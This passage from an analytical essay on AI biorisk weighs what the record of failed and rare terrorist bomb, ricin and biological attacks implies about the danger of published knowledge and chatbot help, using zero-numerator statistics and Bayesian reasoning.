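Several failures fit the view that text did not carry the missing knowledge. They include the bombers who studied online and failed in London and Glasgow, and Najibullah Zazi, who got stuck even after training. In the Active Site laboratory trial, more than nine in ten beginners working without AI also failed. Hong and colleagues let these beginners read discussion forums but not post on them, so they had plenty of text and video but nobody to ask. If this view is right, decades of mostly harmless manuals are almost no evidence of how dangerous a good teacher would be.

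It is less clear whether chatbots are good teachers. In the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored about 28 percent on a virology troubleshooting test with AI and 5 percent with the internet alone. Mid-2025 models made no such difference in the laboratory. Chatbots seem to have become good at answering questions before they became good at guiding beginners through experiments.

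The H5N1 papers and the Cookbook, which millions of people bought without ever building anything, are the best examples of published information that hardly anyone tried to use. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, a search of the Global Terrorism Database, found 390 such attacks from 1970 to 2018, less than 0.3 percent of the total. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, so most people who could carry one out plainly don't want to.

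Better help could still matter, because the number of people who try depends partly on how hard the task looks. Righetti suggests that someone who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. Righetti also roughly estimates that half of the people who start will give up each time the required effort doubles, which is another reason to count saved time as uplift.

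A rare motive can also matter more as the number of capable people grows. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that easier biotechnology could make this group thousands or millions of times larger, and so more likely to include someone who wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe. If one capable person in a million would try, the expected number of attackers is 0.01 among 10,000 capable people and 10 among 10 million. This calculation assumes that newly capable people are as likely to want a catastrophe as the experts were, which nobody knows.

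Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a barrier other than knowledge stopping people first. A more ordinary case is the Cologne ricin maker, whom police arrested before he could attack. While such a barrier holds, better instructions add little unless they also help people get past it. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single step blocks everyone who might try to start an epidemic. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. That comparison fits the multiplying model better than the hardest-step model.

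The best explanation for the record on bombs is that there have been few attempts and that text teaches the necessary skills badly. The lack of nuclear material is enough to explain the record on nuclear terrorism. For engineered viruses, the record doesn't show which explanation is right. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been "less than a couple dozen" biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether knowledge is the barrier.

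### What a run of failures can establish

Suppose n people try something independently and each has the same chance p of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limits given earlier for ricin and Aum are the values of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

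Doctors use this rule for complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from new kinds of operation. The paper gave the rule for n above 30, but it is tolerably accurate for somewhat smaller numbers. For 20 failed attempts, for example, it gives 15 percent, while the exact calculation gives 14.

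Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as about 15 percent, which would be alarming for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. That figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, because the same failures are also compatible with a rate of zero.

With so few attempts, the estimate depends heavily on what one believed beforehand, so two careful people can reasonably disagree about the danger. Winkler, Smith and Fryback redid the calculation in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) using Bayesian statistics, which start from an initial opinion about p and update it. If every value of p seems equally likely at first, the limit is 13.3 percent after 20 failures and 23.8 percent after ten. Other starting points that statisticians also consider neutral give much lower limits, some of them close to zero.

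### Why readers are not attempts

The limit this rule gives depends on what n counts. Suppose 10,000 people read a paper that could help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody carries out a successful attack. With n set to 10,000, the limit on the chance that a random reader attacks successfully is 0.03 percent. If only three readers made a serious attempt, the limit on an attempt's chance of success is 63 percent.

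In published data, few alleged bioterrorism plots led to an attack. For the survey *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, whose 2001 revision covers the whole 20th century, Carus (1998) looked for every reported case of illicit interest in biological agents. The survey lists 54 alleged terrorist cases, but Carus could substantiate only 27, of which 13 were just threats or hoaxes. In eight cases the group apparently acquired an agent, and in five it used one or tried to. One of those five is known to have made people ill, and none has a confirmed death.

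| What counts as an attempt | Cases | Highest chance of a death that fits the record |
|---|---|---|
| Any alleged terrorist interest | 54 | 5% |
| A substantiated case | 27 | 11% |
| Acquiring an agent | 8 | 31% |
| Using an agent or trying to | 5 | 45% |

The limits in the table are exact calculations because the 3/n approximation is too rough for the smaller values of n. The top row shows how often alleged interest ends in a death, and the bottom row shows what happens once someone has an agent and uses it. A better source of help could lead more people from interest to use, the stage where the record is least reassuring.

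Later databases have the same problem. Binder counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including abandoned and foiled plots. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those were biological. No biological attack by terrorists has killed hundreds of people. Using all 593 events as the sample size would put the highest plausible chance of such an attack at 0.5 percent, but using only the 28 biological attacks and attempts puts it at about 10 percent.

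Even an n of 28 is too high for judging the H5N1 papers. Binder reports that every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin, such as ricin, rather than a living germ. So n is zero for the years since the papers appeared, and the rule sets no limit.

The limit also assumes that the attempts were independent, but Aum Shinrikyo's repeated sprayings were not. Binder finds that chemical and biological attacks came in bursts, mainly from Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. If, hypothetically, the 28 biological attacks came from only seven independent groups, the limit would rise from 10 to 35 percent.

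### When silence is weak evidence

The failure of known attempts is one kind of evidence. Another is silence, meaning that nobody is known to have tried or succeeded. The more surprising that silence would be if the information were dangerous, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the H5N1 papers are dangerous or useless to attackers. In the invented example of five groups given earlier, the chance of seeing no attack was about 95 percent if the papers guaranteed success and 100 percent if they were useless. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the papers are dangerous:

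0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.49

Fourteen years of silence have lowered the estimate from 50 percent to 49.

Now suppose that hundreds of people want to use some other published text and have everything else they need. A decade without an attack would be unlikely if the text were dangerous, say 10 percent, and likely if it were harmless, say 90 percent. The same calculation then lowers the estimated chance that the text is dangerous from 50 percent to 10 percent, so silence is strong evidence here that it is harmless.

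Bomb manuals are closer to the second example. They have many willing users, so if they had reliably turned readers into competent bombers, we would probably have seen many more successful bombings. The attack record is therefore stronger evidence of the limits of bomb manuals than of the limits of virology papers.

People who worry about these weapons can also misuse silence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* discusses Earl Warren, a California politician who treated the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans during the Second World War as a sign that they were secretly preparing it. Sabotage was more likely if there were saboteurs, so its absence had to count at least slightly against his theory. In the same way, the absence of an engineered epidemic must count slightly against the idea that one is coming, though it is far from enough to settle the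 question.

### How the record misleads

Databases miss plots, and it is hard to know how many. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some experts felt strongly that the true number of people intending to use ricin was above ten a year. One reason is that American state and local authorities don't have to report ideological plots they stop on their own.

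Plots missing from the record affect the argument in two opposite ways. If there had been 250 serious ricin attempts instead of eight, and none had caused mass deaths, the upper limit on the chance of success would drop from 31 percent to about 1 percent. But the higher count would also mean that far more people wanted to use the poison than the record shows.

A small attack that succeeded could be missing from the record, which would be more worrying than a missing failure, although a large epidemic would be much harder to overlook. Carus writes that virtually all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because their plan depends on the outbreak looking natural. The only attack on his list of terrorist cases confirmed to have caused illness took place in 1984, when members of the Rajneeshee sect contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made about 751 people ill. The first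 official account of that attack appeared only in 1997.

Databases can also contain too much. START says that most earlier ones did, and that their compilers made little effort to check whether events had happened. Totals also change with further research. Carus at first found that only three of 12 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s, but after more research the count was 19 of 27, so a problem that had looked stable now appeared to be growing.

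Most of the famous cases, such as Copeland's and Breivik's, were chosen after their outcomes were known. In *Pick Your POICN*, an article introducing one of the START databases, Binder observes that most research on unconventional terrorism relies on either theory or a handful of prominent cases. Such cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

Binder thinks failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. Of 32 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, at least 12 led to a conventional plot. A British couple, for example, planned a ricin attack in 2016 and then switched to a bomb. Poison attacks are therefore missing from the record partly because some plotters switched to other weapons, and a list of bombings would not show their earlier attempts.

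Governments also increased surveillance and tightened controls on materials after the September 11 attacks, in the same years that the web made instructions much easier to find. Binder notes that rises and falls in the number of foiled and abandoned plots seem to line up with stronger enforcement. Suppose that publication raised the number of competent plots from 10 to 20 a year, while better policing stopped half of them. There would still be 10 attacks a year, and an observer could wrongly conclude that publication had no effect. An observer could also wrongly blame a manual if attacks rose for political reasons just after it appeared.

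All of this would matter less if we could compare the number of attacks with the number that would have happened had the instructions stayed secret. The historical record offers no close comparison, because a text that reaches one country soon reaches the others. The nearest substitute is a randomised trial like Active Site's, but a trial can only compare how well people do a task. It can't measure how many people would want to attack, or how many of them the police would catch.

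### The case for being reassured

There is still a good case that the record is reassuring. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a teaching text on non-proliferation, states that few terrorists have considered biological agents, fewer have seriously tried to develop the ability to use them, and fewer still have tried to use them. It concludes that a crude, small attack is likely but the risk of a sophisticated one with mass deaths is low.

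Someone who agrees could add that the public does not need to know which barrier prevented attacks. The public's concern is the number of attacks, which already reflects motive, skill, materials and policing together. That number stayed low as photocopiers, the web, encrypted apps and cheap biotechnology arrived, though each made instructions easier to spread. A forecaster who had predicted "about the same as before" each time would have been more accurate than nearly all the experts who gave warnings.

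The same person could object that 3/n makes the danger look larger than it is. The rule ignores everything we know apart from the failures themselves, including how hard the weapons are to make. Winkler and colleagues make a similar point with a medical example, in which 167 patients received a new dye for X-ray scans and none reacted badly. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the rate of bad reactions. But the old dye caused serious reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients, and taking that into account lowers the limit to about 0.11 percent. They argue that it is better to be candid about what we know than to adopt the worst case in the name of caution.

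This is right, within limits. Neither 15 percent nor 45 percent is a sound estimate of the next attacker's chances. The long quiet record is also decent evidence that one more bomb manual like the hundreds already available would make little difference.

But the dye calculation works because the new dye resembles the old one. If the new dye worked differently, the old reaction rate would be a poor starting point. Web pages resembled printed manuals in the most important respect, since neither could examine a failed attempt and explain what to change. A source that can do this reliably offers a different kind of help, which very few attackers in the old record had. Those who did usually got it from a human teacher, and they seem to have done better than those who only read.

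The argument also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Governments can sensibly base pipe bomb policy on a low and steady number of attacks, because if the forecast were wrong, they would see a few extra bombings and could respond. With a contagious virus, the first clear sign of a wrong forecast could be an epidemic.
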